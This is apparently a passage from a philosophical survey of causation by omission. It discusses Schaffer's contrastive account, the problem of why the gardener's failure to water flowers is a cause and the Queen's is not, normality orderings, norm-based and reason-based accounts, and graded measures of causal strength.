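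Schaffer's own solution uses contrasts. "The gardener's not watering the flowers" refers to something the gardener actually did, such as napping, and "not watering" marks watering as the contrast. The gardener's napping rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom, but his napping rather than watching the news did not. As for the missing energy, Schaffer points out that watering would have been physically connected to the blossoming. More complicated cases mix actual connections with would-be ones. When a governor fails to stay an execution, there is a would-be connection from the governor to the executioner, an actual one from the executioner through the axe to the prisoner's neck, and a would-be one from the prisoner's blood to the brain.

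Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem* (2013), object that there may be nothing the gardener did instead of watering the flowers, since he might have died before they did. This seems a sound criticism of Schaffer's account of the phrase. It matters less to a structural model, in which a variable for the gardener's watering has the value 0 whether he is asleep, on holiday or dead.

Botterill and Lavelle also argue that Schaffer puts the causal process in the wrong place. In February 1941 doctors in Oxford injected Albert Alexander, a police constable with a severe bacterial infection, with 160 mg of penicillin. His temperature fell within a day, but there was too little penicillin for another large dose, and he died on 15 March. The lack of penicillin caused his death. But to interfere with the process that was killing him, someone would have had to act on the bacteria multiplying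 in his body. Botterill and Lavelle conclude that the causal process was in the multiplying bacteria, not in a connection between the further injection he didn't get and his failure to recover.

An anonymous referee replied that Schaffer need not think that anything passes from the omission to the effect. The reply is good, because Schaffer's condition for the truth of a causal claim requires only that Alexander would have recovered with more penicillin. The objection counts against his description of where the causal force lies, but not against the condition.

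Their own proposal is that "the absence of x caused y" is short for the claim that an earlier situation without x caused y and that, in the circumstances, y depended on the absence of x. Lack of penicillin killed Alexander only because he already had an infection. The proposal handles the case of the dead gardener, and it allows people to speak truly when they say that an absence "caused" something. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) also defends ordinary speakers, rejecting several arguments for denying that absences are causes, including appeals to a simpler inventory of what exists and to the principle that physical events have physical causes.

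### The Queen passes the same test

None of these proposals, by itself, separates the gardener from the Queen. Lavelle and colleagues call this the many absences problem. Suppose milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and neither did anyone else. The laws of nature don't tell us which absence to cite. For example, a plant turns yellow without sunlight, but a strong enough lamp would also have kept it green, so the laws don't tell us whether to cite the missing sunlight or the missing lamp.

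Lewis accepts all these absences as causes. He says an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive at this moment. We don't mention it because there is usually no point. Dowe's definition includes just as many absences, though he calls them quasi-causes.

Here is the problem as a structural model. Let $G$ be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, $Q$ be 1 if the Queen does, and $F$ be 1 if the flowers live. Then

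$$F = \max(G, Q),$$

and all three are in fact 0. Since $[G \leftarrow 1](F = 1)$ and $[Q \leftarrow 1](F = 1)$ are both true, each omission passes the but-for test, and each is a cause on Halpern's definition without our having to freeze anything. Schaffer's rough condition gives the same result. If the Queen was sitting on her throne, her sitting there rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom.

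*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* uses a default world in which the gardener waters the flowers and the Queen doesn't. We can set that beside the two worlds that result from changing one person's behaviour:

| | $G$ | $Q$ | $F$ | What caused the flowers to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Default world | 1 | 0 | 1 | the gardener's not watering them |
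| Tweaked world: the gardener waters | 1 | 0 | 1 | the gardener's not watering them |
| Tweaked world: the Queen waters | 0 | 1 | 1 | the Queen's not watering them |

The default world is the same as the first tweaked world. Calling it the default adds only a reason to change the gardener's behaviour and not the Queen's, and that reason is what we are looking for.

### Reasons to exclude the Queen

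On Schaffer's account, the alternative depends on the conversation. If people are discussing the Queen's watering the flowers, the causal claim about her is true, and Schaffer thinks people resist it because the alternative is so unrealistic. Montminy and Russo doubt this because the claim seems so firmly false. On Schaffer's behalf, they suggest limiting the alternatives to those that are relevant on independent grounds, whatever the conversation. The claim about the Queen could then never be true, but we would still need to know what makes an alternative relevant.

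Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering can exclude her. Writing each world as a list of the values of $G$, $Q$ and $F$, we would naturally rank them like this:

$$(1, 0, 1) \succ (0, 0, 0) \succ (0, 1, 1).$$

The gardener's omission is a cause because the world where he does his job is more normal than what happened. The Queen's omission is not a cause, because the world where he doesn't do his job and she steps in is less normal than what happened. But if the three worlds are equally normal, both omissions are causes, as Lewis holds. If doing nothing is always more normal than doing something, neither is a cause, as Beebee holds. Different orderings can therefore represent every side of the dispute, but they don't settle it.

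In 2005 Sarah McGrath proposed a more definite rule, that an omission causes an outcome if the missing event would normally have prevented it. "Normal" here means what is supposed to happen by some standard, which need not be moral. The absence of rain in June can cause the grass to turn yellow if June is usually wet. An alarm clock's failure to ring can make Kathy late, because a working clock rings at the set time. Cardiologists say that missing heart-wall tissue causes low blood oxygen in some patients, but they don't say this about the absence of the surgical patch that could repair the gap, since healthy hearts have walls and not patches. The rule counts the gardener's failure to water the flowers as a cause, but not the Queen's, because only the gardener is supposed to water them.

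Montminy and Russo adopt most of this but replace duties with reasons. Suppose you would like to water your own flowers, but your mother falls ill in another town and you go to look after her. You have no duty to stay, but your not watering the flowers still causes them to wilt. Montminy and Russo explain this by saying that you had a reason to water them, though a stronger reason to leave, whereas the Queen had no reason to water them.

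Lavelle and colleagues doubt that expectations and responsibilities can solve the whole problem, because people can ask unusual questions. They look for a difference between what happened and a particular alternative outcome. If you ask why the flowers died this summer rather than living as they did last summer, the gardener's omission is a difference between the two summers, but the Queen's isn't, because she didn't water them last summer either. If the Queen waters some roses at Balmoral, and you ask why your flowers died while those roses lived, her not watering yours becomes a sensible answer. This approach explains a good deal without norms. But if the flowers are new this year, there is no earlier summer to compare with, so we have to imagine one and decide again whether the gardener or the Queen waters the flowers in it.

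### A neighbour, a wicked law and a working machine

If a neighbour saw the flowers drooping and had a hose, but had never promised to water them, people may well hesitate over whether the neighbour's not watering them was a cause.

Another example is a town whose law forbids doctors to treat members of a minority. A member of that minority is bleeding, and the only doctor nearby obeys the law and walks past. The patient dies. Surely the doctor's not treating the patient was a cause of the death, although the doctor did what doctors are supposed to do under the town's law and custom.

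| Is the omission a cause? | The Queen | The neighbour | The doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer | if someone is considering the alternative | if someone is considering the alternative | if someone is considering the alternative |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | no | no, if neighbours seldom help | no by the town's law, yes by morality |
| McGrath | no | no | yes, by a moral standard |
| Montminy and Russo | no, if she has no reason to help | yes, if kindness is a reason to help | yes |

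The neighbour is a problem for Montminy and Russo. If kindness gives the neighbour a reason to save the flowers, it presumably also gives the Queen a very weak one, which her other business easily outweighs. But the example of the sick mother was supposed to show that outweighed reasons still count. To exclude the Queen, Montminy and Russo have to say that she has no reason at all, which is much harder to believe if the example involves a famine instead of flowers.

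The doctor's case is a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock, who combine all the senses of "normal" in one ordering. If one world is more normal legally and the other morally, the two may be incomparable, and then the doctor's omission is not a cause. McGrath's account and Montminy and Russo's avoid this because they count an alternative if *some* norm calls for it. But there are many norms. A sect might hold that monarchs must water their subjects' flowers, and that shouldn't make the Queen a cause of the flowers' death. Montminy and Russo could reply that only general human interests matter, but a small group's rule sometimes does seem to matter. If a gang orders a member to shoot a witness and he goes home instead, his not shooting her is a cause of her survival.

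Some absences seem to be causes although nothing has gone wrong. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that "double-prevention mechanisms" are counterexamples to two influential ways of using norms to pick out the absences that are causes. In double prevention, something removes an obstacle that would have stopped the effect. Pulling a gun's trigger, for example, moves a catch that was keeping the gun from firing. The catch is supposed to move, so its absence breaks no rule of proper functioning, yet the gun fires because the catch is out of the way. One could reply that the absence is still unusual, because the catch is in place nearly all the time. That reply is less convincing for a heart valve, which stops blocking the blood at every beat. Comparing two moments handles the valve more easily, since blood was not flowing while the valve blocked it and is flowing now that the valve is open.

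### How much of a cause?

The hesitation over the neighbour may mean that the question needs an answer in degrees, which the measures of causal strength from Icard, Kominsky and Knobe and from Quillien and Lucas can provide.

Suppose that people imagine the gardener not watering the flowers in one version out of ten, the neighbour not watering them in eight out of ten, and the Queen not watering them in 999 out of 1,000. The flowers die only if all three fail to water them, so without any one of these omissions they would have lived. The formulas then give:

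| Not watering the flowers | Icard and colleagues | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the gardener | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| the neighbour | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| the Queen | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The neighbour scores between the gardener and the Queen on both measures. But the first measure gives a score of about 0.08 to everyone in the world who didn't water the flowers, because the flowers die in about 8% of the versions in which that person does nothing. The correlation for such people is close to zero, which better matches how we ordinarily think about the Queen.

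These figures come from invented probabilities, not from anyone's answers. The closest result so far comes from the story of the professor and the pens, but taking a pen is an action, not an omission. In a 2007 study, Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery asked people about absences, and they took the results to count against Beebee's view of how ordinary speakers use "caused". Botterill and Lavelle find the examples too odd to support much of a conclusion. They also cite a later survey in which philosophers were able to predict the participants' responses.

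### Does causation depend on morality?

Suppose that in each of two identical gardens, a gardener naps through a dry month and the flowers die. One gardener's contract is void because of a clerk's mistake that nobody has noticed. If a gardener's duty is what makes his omission a cause, then only the gardener with the valid contract caused the flowers to die, even though the mistake had no effect on the soil, the water or the nap.

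Lewis has an argument that makes this look worse. He compares the actual world with one where gods care whether you die. Apollo needs you never to die and orders an underling to make sure of it. The underling tries to prevent your birth but fails, so you are born and eventually die. Apollo could rightly complain that your birth caused your death. But nothing on earth differs between the two worlds, and Lewis finds it hard to believe that idle differences in heaven could affect what causes what on earth. He concludes that your birth is a cause of your death in the actual world too, although this is hardly worth saying. The clerk's mistake seems just as idle as the differences in heaven.

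McGrath accepts that causation has a normative component. She thinks the alternatives are worse, since without norms we must say either that omissions never cause anything or that they cause far more than common sense allows. Many of the norms concern rainfall or clocks rather than morality, which makes the view slightly easier to accept, but the only difference between the two gardens is a duty. Henne's (2019) dissertation develops several normative accounts of omissions and of the language we use for them, but ends by giving reasons to doubt such models.

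For Halpern and Hitchcock, the same equation holds in both gardens, and the duty affects only which facts we pick out as causes. Schaffer can say that even the four-place causal claims are the same and true in both. On his account, the contract only makes people more likely to compare the nap with watering. This is the cleanest answer to the objection, but it also makes the claim about the Queen, with its contrasts filled in, true in both gardens. Reiss's slides, *Contrastive Causation*, treat that claim as false, which is one of his reasons for wanting a rule of admissibility.

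Beebee draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to common sense, Jones's failure to close the fire doors caused the fire, but the failure of some stranger miles away did not. Counting every such absence as a cause therefore conflicts with common sense about as badly as counting none, and she prefers to count none. Her conclusion doesn't follow if McGrath is right that norms can be part of causation, because common sense could then be right about both Jones and the stranger.
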